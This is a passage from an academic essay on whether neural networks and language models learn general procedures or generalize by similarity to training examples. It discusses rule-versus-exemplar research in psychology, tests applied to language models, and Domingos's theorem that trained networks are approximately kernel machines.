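A system's limits also affect what its failures show. Barman and colleagues expect a model that has learned the addition rule to keep working on longer numbers, or at least to get worse gradually as memory or precision runs out. In their tests, accuracy was nearly perfect at the trained lengths and collapsed beyond them. This is evidence that the model had not learned a general procedure, but it is not conclusive, because a ten-digit calculator also fails abruptly at the eleventh digit even though its circuits carry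 from one column to the next. Interpreting such a failure requires finding out whether the system's steps are wrong or it has only reached the limit of its capacity.

### Where the procedure runs

A language model can answer an addition problem in a single pass, write out the steps as text, or write a program that does the addition. In a single pass, the input goes through a fixed number of layers before the model produces the next token. The model has to do all the carrying for that token within those layers, whether a carry crosses two columns or a hundred.

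If the model writes out its work, it can use each written result to produce the next one. Longer problems then get more steps, and each step can be as simple as adding one column. Training data can easily contain all 200 cases of that step. The coverage account might then explain how the model performs each step, while the algorithmic account explains how the steps fit together. The model still has to find the right digits and keep its place. *Differentiable Exact Learning* reports that, even with written steps and other aids, transformers generalize only to numbers about two to seven times as long as those they trained on.

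The model can also write a line of code and have a computer run it. This gives correct sums for very long numbers, but the programming language supplies the procedure for adding. The model itself has learned to recognize an addition problem and copy the numbers correctly.

The question of whether such aids should count also arises for people. In discussing the computational power of the human mind, Aaronson asks why pencil and paper should be allowed if a computer is not. Under the algorithmic account, either can count, as long as one says which system runs the procedure. *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers* notes that a fixed transformer with a fixed context window can become part of a universal computer if one adds external memory. The transformer has not changed, so the added generality comes from the larger system.

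*Differentiable Exact Learning* builds this division into its method by training a small controller on observations of an expert's actions in an external environment with unlimited space. The controller generalizes to extremely long inputs, but it is given the environment and learns only how to act in it.

### Marks of a procedure

If accuracy cannot define a procedure and no real network has unlimited range, we can instead ask what column addition has that a full table lacks. One candidate is a single operation that the system reuses at every position. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 99-parameter model whose design forces this reuse. After training on 16-bit binary addition, the model was right on every test at every length tried, including 111…1 + 1, where the carry has to cross the whole number. But reuse alone is not enough, because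 a nearest-neighbor rule also applies one operation to every input when it compares that input with stored examples.

Another possible criterion is whether the network uses intermediate results. Column addition produces carries and then uses them, while a lookup table of whole sums has none. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) studies networks that learn insertion sort, a method that puts items into a sorted list one at a time. Because the intermediate states of insertion sort are known, researchers can check the network's steps as well as its final list. But a network trained on addition might record the carry without using it to produce the answer. Researchers would have to change the record and see whether the answer changes.

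The last candidate is a description that does not grow with the range it covers. For addition, the number of table entries grows as follows:

| Scheme | Ten digits | Twenty digits |
|---|---|---|
| One table of whole sums | 10²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ |
| A separate table for each column | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| One table shared by all columns | 200 | 200 |

A learned algorithm has to describe the steps that the network carries out, because a rule can describe behavior without producing it. Kepler's ellipse, for example, describes a planet's path, but the planet doesn't calculate an ellipse to follow it. By this standard, having learned an algorithm can be a matter of degree. A network that uses one table for the first eight columns and separate tables for the last two is much closer to column addition than to memorization, but it has no way to add an eleventh column.

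## How rules and similarity can imitate each other

Long before deep learning, psychologists debated whether people categorize things by rules or by remembered examples. To identify a dog, a person might apply a rule, such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog", or compare the animal with remembered dogs, which psychologists call exemplars or instances. Rules correspond roughly to the algorithmic account and remembered examples to the coverage account. Psychologists found that either kind of theory can often reproduce the other's predictions.

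### Turning a rule into a similarity measure

Hahn and Chater give a construction that turns any rule into a measure of similarity. Let R(x) be the rule's output for the input x, and define the distance D between two inputs as follows:

D(x, y) = 0 if R(x) = R(y), and D(x, y) = 1 otherwise.

This is the existence premise of the collapse argument, stated with a distance instead of a representation. Copying the answer of the nearest stored example therefore agrees with the rule again. In the parity task, the distance D from 011 to 101 is 0, but the distance from 011 to 111 is 1, although 011 and 111 differ in only one bit.

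Rules can also imitate similarity. To find the stored example nearest to a new item, one scores how similar the new item is to each stored example and picks the example with the highest score. These steps are a rule, so one could describe all reasoning by similarity as rule-following.

The problem also arises outside artificial constructions. Hahn and Chater discuss a rule of thumb from a 1991 study by Allen and Brooks, in which something is a "builder" if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. Comparing each case with a prototype that has all three features, and accepting any match on two or more, would give the same answers. So would a single artificial neuron that counts the features and fires when the count reaches two. All three methods accept the same four of the eight possible combinations of features.

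### Hahn and Chater's criterion

Hahn and Chater think rules and similarity can still be distinguished by how people use stored knowledge, since people can use the same piece of knowledge either way. Someone who knows that monkeys like bananas can apply this as a rule to a particular monkey, or reason by similarity that gorillas probably like bananas too.

Their criterion has two parts. The first is whether the new item must match the stored knowledge strictly. The dog rule either applies or does not, whereas a new animal can resemble a remembered dog to any degree. The second is whether the stored knowledge is more abstract than the description of the new item. The rule includes only barking and fur, but the memory of a dog also includes its size, color and teeth, as does the description of the new animal. Combining the two parts gives four possibilities.

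| | Stored knowledge as specific as the new item | Stored knowledge more abstract than the new item |
|---|---|---|
| Strict match | A memory bank, which recognizes only exact repeats | A rule |
| Partial match | Similarity to stored examples | Some prototypes, such as a list of typical features of which an item needs only enough |

A process that does not match the new item against anything stored falls outside the table altogether.

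Hahn and Chater argue that D is not a real similarity measure, because such a measure should depend on shared properties, come in degrees and be highest for identical items. D depends on one property, has only two values and treats different items as identical whenever the rule gives them the same output. But a small change to D avoids these objections. For the three-bit strings, we can add to D one hundredth of the number of bits in which two strings differ. The new distance comes in degrees and is zero only for identical strings. The nearest stored example still gives the right answer, because strings of the same parity are at most 0.02 apart and strings of different parity are at least 1.01 apart.

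Their better reply distinguishes systems that use a rule or a comparison from systems whose behavior merely fits one. A motorist who stops at a red light because she knows the traffic regulations is following a rule, since a stored representation of the rule affects her behavior. A planet that moves along Kepler's ellipse merely fits a rule. Likewise, two similar rocks thrown into water make similar splashes, but the water has not compared the rocks. So even if the modified distance fits a network's answers, the network answers by that distance only if it makes a comparison internally.

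The same reply works against the claim that all similarity is rule-following. A system's way of measuring similarity can be built into its machinery without being stored as a rule. Even if it were stored as a rule, that rule would be so general that calling the system "rule-based" would tell us little. In the builder example, Hahn and Chater therefore count the three methods as different processes with the same results. They expect such processes to differ in how they learn, how easy they are to modify and how they behave when the input is noisy.

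### Where a neural network falls

By this criterion, an ordinary neural network uses neither rules nor similarity. Hahn and Chater considered networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting parameters to reduce errors. Such a network keeps its weights but no copies of its training inputs, and multiplying an input by the weights and adding the products doesn't measure similarity. For example, a unit with weights (1, 1) gives 2 for the input (1, 1), which is identical to its weights, and 6 for the input (3, 3), which is farther away. Similar inputs do tend to produce similar outputs, and researchers can often extract rules that describe a network's behavior. But Hahn and Chater don't think this means the network compares inputs or follows rules, just as they don't think so for the splashes.

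Their standard is stricter than the coverage and algorithmic accounts require. A pocket calculator has circuits that carry from one column to the next, but it stores no statement of the rule for carrying. It therefore does not follow the rule for addition in their sense, but it does run a procedure, which is all the algorithmic account requires. Similarly, the coverage account allows training examples to influence an answer through the weights, even if the network keeps no copies of them. One can write some trained networks as weighted sums over their training examples, so the absence of copies is less decisive than it seemed in 1998.

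Transformers are harder to classify. Their attention mechanism compares a vector at the current position with vectors from earlier positions, then combines information from those positions based on the comparisons. If the prompt contains worked examples, they serve as stored items that the network can compare with the new one, much as in the similarity cell of the table.

### One process or two

Others doubted that rules and similarity involve two separate kinds of process. Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999) reported an experiment in which eight people saw numbers that a hidden computer program accepted, then rated how likely it was to accept others. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated other powers of two near 1 and all other numbers near 0, as if they had found a rule. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they gave gradually lower ratings to numbers farther from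 the examples, as if they were judging similarity.

His Bayesian model produces both patterns in the same way. It averages the predictions of 5,083 hypotheses, each a set of numbers such as "even numbers" or "15 to 24", weighted by their probability given the examples. If the examples are a random sample from a set with |h| members, the probability of drawing those n examples is 1/|h|ⁿ, so the examples are more probable under a smaller set. The first group of examples is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as probable under the six powers of two from 2 to 64 as under the 50 even numbers. This one hypothesis dominates the average, and the result looks like a rule. The second group is only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4, times as probable under "16 to 23" as under "15 to 24", so many overlapping ranges contribute to the average, and the result looks like similarity.

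The full model fitted people's ratings better (R² = 0.91) than a version restricted to similarity (0.74) or to the single most specific rule (0.47). So a change from similarity-like to rule-like answers does not show whether a learner has switched processes. Tenenbaum left open the possibility that the brain approximates the full model with separate circuits for the two special cases.

In *The rules versus similarity distinction*, Pothos (2005) placed rules and similarity on a single continuum. A process is a rule if one property or a few determine how a person classifies an object, and overall similarity if most of the relevant properties do. Judging that something is red would be near the rule end, and judging that it is a telephone would be near the similarity end.

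Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, objected that this turns evidence about a process into the definition of the process. Suppose two people see the example MSSX and then judge whether other strings of letters are grammatical. One counts the changes needed to turn MSSX into the new string, and the other checks the new string against a grammar. Both accept MSSSX, and both have to look at every letter, so the number of properties they use does not distinguish them. A longer string such as MSSSSSSX might distinguish them, because it fits the grammar but is much less similar to the example. But if the pattern of answers defines the process, adding the longer string to the test changes which process the second person used to judge MSSSX.

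Other replies to Pothos proposed different tests. In *Rules work on one representation; similarity compares two representations*, Bailey (2005) distinguished rules from similarity by the number of representations each uses. In *The discontinuity between rules and similarity*, Dominey (2005) argued that Pothos should have shown that one mechanism, such as a neural network, could cover the whole continuum.

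A more pessimistic view is that experiments cannot separate the two kinds of theory. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou raised this doubt in a 1990 chapter on the "indistinguishability" of exemplar memory and abstraction. According to Hahn and Chater, his argument depends on an "ideal abstraction" that keeps all the information in the examples, so that anything a person could work out from the examples could also come from the abstraction. Hahn and Chater reply that an abstraction has to lose some information to be useful for generalizing, and that even Barsalou's own abstractions do not contain enough to reconstruct the individual examples.

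Stored examples can also produce an abstraction at the time of recall. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, simulated a memory that stores only a separate trace of each experience. When given a category's name, the memory activates each trace according to how similar it is to the name, then returns the traces' combined content, which is an abstract prototype. A learner that can describe a typical dog therefore need not have stored that description.

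Hahn and Chater agree that no single experiment is likely to separate all rule theories from all similarity theories, because almost everything a theory predicts depends on which rules or similarities it assumes. They are more hopeful about comparing specific theories and combining several kinds of evidence. For instance, they suggest looking at errors, because someone who misremembers a rule should make mistakes across a range of cases, while someone who misremembers one example should make them only on cases close to it.

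Other research supports their caution. In *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning*, a rule model and an exemplar model both predicted people's average answers extremely well, but neither predicted every individual's pattern well. In *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, Donkin, Newell and colleagues (2015) compared 27 models and found that the strategy people appeared to use depended heavily on which models and data the researchers considered. The review *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* concludes that people rely on rules when items are easy to confuse and on exemplars when items are distinct.

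### A test with three conditions

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) adapted this research into a test for machine learning systems. In their illustration, green objects are called "daxes" and purple objects "feps", regardless of shape. After seeing labeled examples, the learner has to name a green circle, which it has not seen before. The test has three conditions, which differ in their training examples.

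| Condition | Daxes in training | Feps in training | Rule learner's answer | Exemplar learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond | Purple circle | Either | Either |
| Zero-shot | Green diamond | Purple diamond | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond | Purple diamond, purple circle | Dax | Either |

Here, a rule learner uses the fewest features that explain the examples, while an exemplar learner compares objects on all their features. In the cue-conflict condition, color and shape explain the names equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the learner prefers. In the zero-shot condition, both kinds of learner should say "dax", because only color links the green circle to one name rather than the other.

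In the partial-exposure condition, the purple circle makes the difference. It shows a rule learner that feps can have either shape, so only color matters. But for an exemplar learner, the green circle now shares its color with a dax and its shape with a fep. The score is the accuracy lost by adding this example:

score = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy.

A pure rule learner scores 0. An exemplar learner that is always right in the zero-shot condition and guesses in the partial-exposure condition scores 0.5.

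Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the test on points in a plane, where one coordinate determined the label. A linear classifier, which can only draw a straight boundary, scored 0. When they also gave it the product of the two coordinates, its score rose, but a penalty that favored using few features brought it back to 0. Gaussian processes, which predict from similarity to training points, scored high, especially when similarity fell off quickly with distance. Neural networks scored in between. Widening a network from 2 hidden units to 16 raised its score, but arranging 16 units in four layers instead of one made no difference.

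In a test with movie reviews, a small network had to classify reviews as positive or negative, and the irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film". The network classified about 84% of the test reviews correctly in the zero-shot condition but only 30.1% in the partial-exposure condition, for a score of 0.54. An exemplar learner that gave both features equal weight would not fall below 50%. The network's 19.7% accuracy in the cue-conflict condition suggests that the word "film" was also easier for it to learn than sentiment.

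Image classifiers trained on photographs of faces also tended to behave like exemplar learners, even when neither feature was easier to learn. One small classifier, trained without any blond men, identified 60% of blond men as male. When the researchers also removed blond women from the training data, this rose to 75%. Including blond women had made the classifier worse at identifying blond men, as one would expect if it answered by similarity, because blond women share their hair color but are labeled female.

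Adding the extra example also creates a correlation of 0.58 between the relevant and irrelevant features. This correlation alone does not seem to explain the lower accuracy, because other training mixtures with the same correlation gave results much closer to the zero-shot condition. Dasgupta and colleagues did not establish which properties of a network cause a high score, and their networks were far smaller than current language models.

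### Why the features have to come first

The predictions in the table are for an exemplar learner that weights color and shape equally. If a difference in color instead counts ten times as much as a difference in shape, the green circle in the partial-exposure condition is at distance 1 from the green diamond and distance 10 from the purple circle. The learner then labels the green circle "dax" and scores 0, like a rule learner, although it only compares objects with remembered examples.

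A different choice of features can reverse the answer. Suppose the learner describes each object by its shape and by whether it belongs to the pair "green circle or purple diamond". These two features carry the same information as color and shape. The green circle now shares its shape with the purple circle and its pair membership with the purple diamond. It shares neither feature with the green diamond, so an exemplar learner will say "fep".

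Dasgupta and colleagues could check their score against known rule and exemplar models because they had chosen the coordinates in the plane. They note that this is difficult for text and images, where networks learn their own features. A score of 0 indicates that the irrelevant feature did not affect the network's accuracy. But a network could score 0 either by running a procedure or by comparing examples in a representation that ignores the feature, as the collapse argument implies.

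A high score is also ambiguous, because the rule "it is a dax if it is green and a diamond" fits every example in the partial-exposure condition. A learner using this rule would call the green circle a fep, and the test would count that answer as exemplar-based. The test in effect measures how many features a learner uses, which is the learner's position on Pothos's continuum. It is therefore open to Hahn's objection that a pattern of answers does not define the process behind them.

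### Tests on language models

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used the partial-exposure test to compare what transformers learn in training with what they learn from a prompt. Small transformers tested on artificial data followed the rule when the examples came from training, but chose the two labels equally often, like exemplar learners, when the examples were in the prompt.

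A language model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based even when the examples were in the prompt. It was biased toward color over shape, so the researchers compared its answers with those in a control condition where neither feature was more predictive. A model with 7 billion parameters was less rule-based, and one with 1 billion behaved like a pure exemplar learner. Training also had an effect, since a small transformer trained on problems that required a rule became rule-based with examples in the prompt.

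In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-J, an older language model with public training data, with complete rule and exemplar models fitted to words from the same data. Each model then turned invented adjectives into nouns by adding "-ity" or "-ness". The table shows how often the better rule model and the better exemplar model agreed with GPT-J.

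| Adjective ending | Rule model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 70.3% |

The rule and exemplar models made the same predictions for the regular endings, "-able" and "-ish", so only the irregular endings could distinguish them. For the invented word "pepulative", the rule model chose "-ity", its usual answer for words in "-tive". The exemplar model chose "-ness", partly because the training data contained "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. GPT-J also chose "-ness". But the difference between the models for "-ive" was not statistically significant, and even the exemplar model disagreed with GPT-J on about 30% of the irregular words.

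GPT-J was also more confident about nouns that were common in its training data than about rare ones, even for regular endings. Hofmann and colleagues argue that this excludes rules, since a rule should treat every word with the same ending alike. The result suggests that GPT-J retains information about individual words, but a network could do that and also have a general procedure for new words. Its confidence about familiar words would then be weak evidence of how it handles new ones.

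Showing that a model has never seen the test items also doesn't settle whether it uses rules or similarity. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested language models on the rules of invented languages and searched eight training corpora for 19 strings from its prompts and answers. Only one string appeared, in unrelated contexts. This makes it implausible that the models recalled the answers, but they could still have relied on similarity to other material about language.

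A good fit to human behavior does not show that a language model represents explicit rules either, since different kinds of model can fit the same answers. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, found that language models matched people's answers at least as well as Bayesian models that build explicit rules from logical parts.

The order in which a model learns can be misleading too. In a 2026 study, Jian and Manning followed the training of GPT-2 small, an early language model. It began to distinguish classes of verbs, such as "give" and "sell" from "go" and "walk", about 50 training steps before it distinguished verbs within a class. They took this as evidence that it learned abstractions first. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, found the same order in simulated learners that memorize each verb separately.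 These learners estimate the probability that word t follows verb v as

P(t | v) = (count + k) / (n + kV),

where count is the number of times t has followed v, n is the number of observations of v, V is the size of the vocabulary and k sets how cautious the learner is. With 1,000 words and k = 0.001, a single observation raises a word's estimated probability from 0.1% to about 50%. With k = 1, it raises it to only about 0.2%. The less cautious learner distinguished individual verbs first in 99% of runs, while the more cautious one distinguished classes first in 70%.

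This happens because of how the researchers measured the two kinds of learning. A learner counts as distinguishing classes when verbs in different classes are consistently farther apart than verbs in the same class, even if all the distances are tiny. It counts as distinguishing individual verbs only when they are at least a fixed distance apart. A cautious learner changes its estimates slowly, so it tends to meet the relative standard for classes before the fixed standard for individual verbs.

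Houghton and Kapatsinski argue that the order of learning cannot show that GPT-2 does more than memorize, though they do not conclude that it only memorizes. They also doubt that a network's knowledge of a class can be separated from its knowledge of individual words, since part of learning how people use "give" is learning what it has in common with "sell". Even so, one could change what a network has learned about "give" and see whether its predictions for "sell" change too. The simulated memorizers' predictions for "sell" would not change, because each verb has its own counts.

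## Trained networks written as weighted sums of their training examples

Hahn and Chater argued that a neural network does not answer by similarity, partly because it keeps no copies of its training inputs. A theorem from 2020 seems to undermine this argument. It shows that the output of any network trained by the standard method can be written as a weighted sum over its training examples, with weights that depend on a kind of similarity. If that sum described how networks get their answers, the coverage account would be true of all of them. A simpler case, in which a rule and a weighted sum of examples give the same predictions, makes the theorem easier to interpret.

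### A rule and a sum with the same predictions

Psychologists also debate whether people use rules or similarity to learn relationships between quantities, such as how hard to press a gas pedal for a given acceleration. According to rule theories, people estimate a function of a particular type, such as a straight line. According to similarity theories, people associate inputs with outcomes and expect similar inputs to have similar outcomes. Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues pointed out in *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes* (2008) that each kind of theory resembles a statistical method, and that the two methods are equivalent.

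Bayesian linear regression resembles the rule theories. It gives every possible line a prior probability, updates these probabilities on the data and averages the lines' predictions. Gaussian process regression resembles the similarity theories and never mentions a line. It starts from a kernel K(x, x′), which states how closely the outputs for two inputs should go together, and predicts

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

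with weights aᵢ that make the sum fit the training answers.

Suppose the training points are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and consider only lines through the origin. The rule method finds y = 2x and predicts 200 for x = 100. The similarity method, with the kernel K(x, x′) = xx′, gives the two examples weights of 0.4 and 0.8:

f(100) = 0.4 × (100 × 1) + 0.8 × (100 × 2) = 40 + 160 = 200.

For any x, the sum is 0.4x + 1.6x = 2x. The methods also agree when the data are noisy. With a noise variance of 0.01 and a prior variance of 1 for the slope, both predict 199.6. Every prior over functions of this kind has a matching kernel, and every kernel has a matching prior, although the matching functions may have infinitely many terms.

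The kernel xx′ is an odd measure of similarity, because it makes 100 50 times as similar to 2 as 2 is to itself. Most people would expect similarity to fall with distance, as it does for the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²). This second kernel can fit the same two points, with weights of about 0.61 and 3.78, but its predictions elsewhere are very different.

| New input | Rule y = 2x | Kernel xx′ | Kernel exp(−(x − x′)²) |
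|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3.42 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 0.00 |

At x = 100, the decaying kernel is almost zero for both examples, so the prediction returns to its prior value of 0. The kernel xx′ also gives a weighted sum over the same two examples, but it continues the line. Its prediction at x = 100 is 20 times the first training answer plus 40 times the second, so the sum is not a weighted average.

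Psychologists found the same difference in models of how people learn functions. An early similarity model, in which associations weakened with distance, interpolated well but extrapolated poorly, so its creators added a step that extends a straight line. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) compared the predictions of models using different kernels with those of people who had learned a quadratic curve. Outside the training range, people's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with those of a model with only linear kernels and 0.92 with those of a model with only a quadratic kernel.

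Lucas and colleagues place the equivalence at Marr's computational level and leave open which steps people carry out, so the equivalence does not imply that rules and similarity are the same process.

### Domingos's theorem

In these examples, the researcher picks the kernel. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived one from the training of the network itself. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the parameters w in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of the network's errors on the training data. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x would change if each parameter changed slightly. The tangent kernel multiplies the gradients for two inputs entry by entry and adds up the products:

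K_w(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

It is large when the same parameter changes would move both outputs strongly in the same direction. A training step on x′ then also has a large effect on the output for x.

The theorem follows in four steps.

1. If the training steps are very small, the parameters change at the rate dw/dt = −Σ Lᵢ′ ∇f(xᵢ). Here Lᵢ′ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output for training example i. For squared error, halved for convenience, −Lᵢ′ is the amount by which that output falls short of the correct answer.
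2. By the chain rule, the output for any input x changes at the rate df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dw/dt = −Σ Lᵢ′ K_w(x, xᵢ).
3. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives f(x) = f₀(x) − Σ ∫ Lᵢ′ K_w(x, xᵢ) dt, where f₀ is the untrained model.
4. The path kernel, K_path(x, xᵢ) = ∫ K_w(x, xᵢ) dt, is the tangent kernel added up over training. If aᵢ is the average of −Lᵢ′ over training, weighted by the tangent kernel, then f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ aᵢ K_path(x, xᵢ).

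The same two points, (1, 2) and (2, 4), can be used to train the model f(x) = wx, with w starting at 0. The model's gradient with respect to w is x, so its tangent kernel is xx′ throughout training. As w approaches 2, the shortfall on each example shrinks. Added up over training, the shortfalls come to exactly 0.4 for the first example and 0.8 for the second. Step 3 therefore gives the same sum as the Gaussian process.

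Domingos concluded that deep networks in effect memorize their training examples and match each new input against them. This would make them a form of kernel machine, an older type of model that predicts with weighted sums of its training examples, except that a network stores the examples on top of one another in its parameters instead of separately. He also doubted that deep learning discovers new representations, because the features it compares are gradients of a function that its designers fixed in advance. In his view, the theorem helps explain why networks can fail as inputs move away from the nearest training example.

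Yet Domingos also noted that inputs far apart can have similar gradients. The peaks of a sine wave, for example, are all close together by this measure, however far apart they are on the number line. A network could therefore match an input to examples that do not resemble it in any ordinary sense.

### Objections to the memory interpretation

In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has a fixed weight. Domingos notes that in his formula the weights aᵢ and the starting value f₀ depend on the new input, but he thinks the weights still play a similar role. If the weights could vary freely, the formula would explain nothing about a particular network, because it could represent any function g. Even with a single training example x₁, setting a₁(x) = g(x)/K(x, x₁) would make the sum equal g wherever the kernel is not zero. Domingos's formula has some content only because the course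 of training determines its weights.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, also find the dependence on the new input hard to interpret and suggest stopping at step 3. At that step, the weight on each example changes during training but is the same for every new input. The change in the network's output at each moment is a kernel machine, and the finished network is the accumulation of many different kernel machines.

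Another objection is that training shapes the kernel. An ordinary kernel machine usually uses a kernel chosen beforehand, but the tangent kernel depends on the parameters, which change during training. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* traces this in a small network trained to separate points on a circle from points inside it. As training went on, the 100 training points most similar to a given point under the tangent kernel came increasingly from one class. In image classifiers, training raised the similarity between images of the same class and lowered it between classes.

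This weakens Domingos's doubt about learned representations, since a network that compares examples using a similarity it learned for the task has learned something like a representation. His view better fits the theoretical limit of infinitely wide networks, where the tangent kernel barely changes during training. But real networks perform much better than models with fixed kernels of this kind.

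The derivation also applies to any differentiable model, including one that computes the right function everywhere. Let P(x) be a short program that counts the ones in a string and returns 1 if the count is odd and −1 if it is even. Suppose the model f(x) = wP(x) starts with w = 0 and is trained on a single string with an odd number of ones. Training moves w to 1, and the model is then right about strings of every length. The model gets its answers by counting, but Domingos's theorem also correctly describes it as a sum over one training example. The kernel in that sum is proportional to P(x)P(x′), so two strings count as similar when they have the same parity, much as in Hahn and Chater's construction.

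The sum also doesn't show that the examples are still in the model. Training f(x) = wx on the single point (3, 6) gives w = 2, just as training on (1, 2) and (2, 4) does. The two trained models are identical, although their sums contain different examples, and nobody could tell from w = 2 which examples produced it. A large network's parameters may preserve far more about its training data, but showing this would take separate evidence. The sum describes how the parameters got their values, whereas the algorithmic account is about what the network does with them.

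### An exact formula for classifiers

Domingos's formula is exact only for infinitely small training steps. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact version for steps of ordinary size. For each step, this version uses the training examples' gradients at the old parameters, because those gradients determine the step. It averages the new input's gradient along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. This gives one kernel machine per step, and the network's output is the sum of their outputs.

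For many classifiers, these combine into a single kernel machine whose weights do not depend on the new input. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If we treat the calculation of log probabilities as part of the network, the loss changes with the network's outputs at a constant rate of −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the weights stay the same throughout training. With squared error, the rate depends on the remaining error, so the weights change. A single kernel machine also requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues ensured by setting the parameters of its last layer to zero.

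This answers the objection about weights for these classifiers, but not the objections about the kernel. The errors that affected the weights in Domingos's formula now affect the kernel, because the gradient of a log probability is smaller once the network is confident of the correct class.

In a test with three artificial classes of points, the exact formula reproduced the network's outputs to within the computer's rounding error. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the formula matched the outputs closely when the researchers evaluated the new input's gradient at 200 points along each step. It matched poorly when they used one point per step, as in earlier versions of the formula.

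In most directions, the kernel values and the confidence of the predictions increased with ordinary distance from the training data. Domingos's explanation of why networks fail far from their training examples assumes instead that kernel values decrease with distance. These confident predictions were not necessarily right, and Bell and colleagues see the high confidence as a possible reason why networks fail on unfamiliar inputs. Although the network was an exact kernel machine, its predictions did not return to a starting value the way they do with the decaying kernel in the table.

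### Filling in shapes

Courtois and colleagues tested whether networks can learn a procedure despite the theorem. Their networks received the outline of a shape and had to fill it in. A simple procedure for this goes along each row of pixels, counts the outline marks passed, and treats a pixel as inside the shape when the count is odd.

They first designed a network for single rows of 128 pixels so that they could work out parameters that carry out the procedure exactly. They then trained it from scratch on 10,000 of the more than 10¹⁴ possible rows with 10 marks. On rows with 20 marks, its error was about 10⁻⁷, and Courtois and colleagues agree that it had learned the correct algorithm.

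This success was fragile. Narrower versions of the network reached the solution only if they started very close to it, and a version with a larger filter in one layer never reached it. With extra layers, the network reached an approximate solution, with an error of about 10⁻³ on rows with 10 marks and 10⁻² on rows with 20.

After training on 10,000 whole outlines, a U-Net, a common type of image network, produced filled shapes that overlapped the correct ones by 99.80%. It also filled some tricky new shapes perfectly, but the overlap fell to 51% on an even more complex shape. Courtois and colleagues conclude that networks learn only from similarity, as Domingos argued, and that nothing guarantees they will extrapolate.

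The U-Net's failure is good evidence that it had not learned the general procedure. It is weaker evidence for Domingos's interpretation, because the derivation does not distinguish the row network that extrapolated from the networks that did not. The researchers also trained the U-Net with a more elaborate method than plain gradient descent, and their version of the theorem does not cover that method.

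The choice of training method can greatly affect how well a network generalizes. In a smaller task, the network had to decide whether the middle pixel of a row was inside the shape. With two marks per row, plain gradient descent produced a network that was right on all 2,016 possible inputs. With more marks, its accuracy dropped outside the training set, but switching to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, fixed this.

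### Random batches and untrained parameters

*On Interpolation Formulas* gives a formula for Adam, which Courtois and colleagues could not derive, and for three other common methods that train on small random batches. Because the batches are random, the formulas give the network's average output over many possible training runs. They are approximate, and their error shrinks in proportion to the step size or, for Adam, to the square root of the step size. Some of the methods let the influence of earlier steps fade, and some rescale each parameter's contribution to the kernel, but each formula is still a sum over training examples. The proofs require smooth networks, so they do not strictly cover networks that replace negative values with zero.

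The same work cites the entangled digits 5 to 9 as evidence that networks mainly memorize and interpolate, but one would expect this result whether the network interpolated or learned an algorithm. It was trained only on the digits 0 to 4, so nothing required it to tell the others apart, and a procedure for recognizing the first five digits would not also recognize the other five.

Printed digits are a better test, because the correct classes are the same as in training. A network trained on all ten handwritten digits recognized printed versions of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 fairly well and 6, 7 and 9 poorly. Accuracy tended to be higher for digits whose printed and handwritten versions were more similar according to the tangent kernel. This supports the coverage account when similarity is measured by the learned kernel. But the kernel and the answers come from the same trained network, so the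 correlation may partly reflect that the network responds similarly to both versions.

A simpler experiment shows how a network can fail outside its training range. A network with six hidden units was trained on y = 2x + 1 with inputs between 0 and 1.98. Each unit outputs zero until the input passes a threshold. When all six thresholds started at 1, the test error fell steadily. When one started at 2 instead, that unit output zero on every training input, so training never adjusted it. On test inputs above 2, the unit became active and added an untrained contribution to the answer, which kept the test error higher. Both networks learned by the same method from the same examples, so the form of the sum cannot explain the difference.

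### When a sum would limit extrapolation

The formulas show that training examples affect a network's answer to a new input through the similarity between their gradients and the gradient at that input. They do not limit how far the network can extrapolate, because a weighted sum using the kernel xx′ has the same form and, when fitted to points on the line y = 2x, continues that line forever.

A limit would have to come from an independent fact about the kernel. Suppose that, for a new input x, the sizes of the weights add up to at most A and the kernel between x and every training example is at most δ in size. Then

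|f(x) − f₀(x)| ≤ Aδ,

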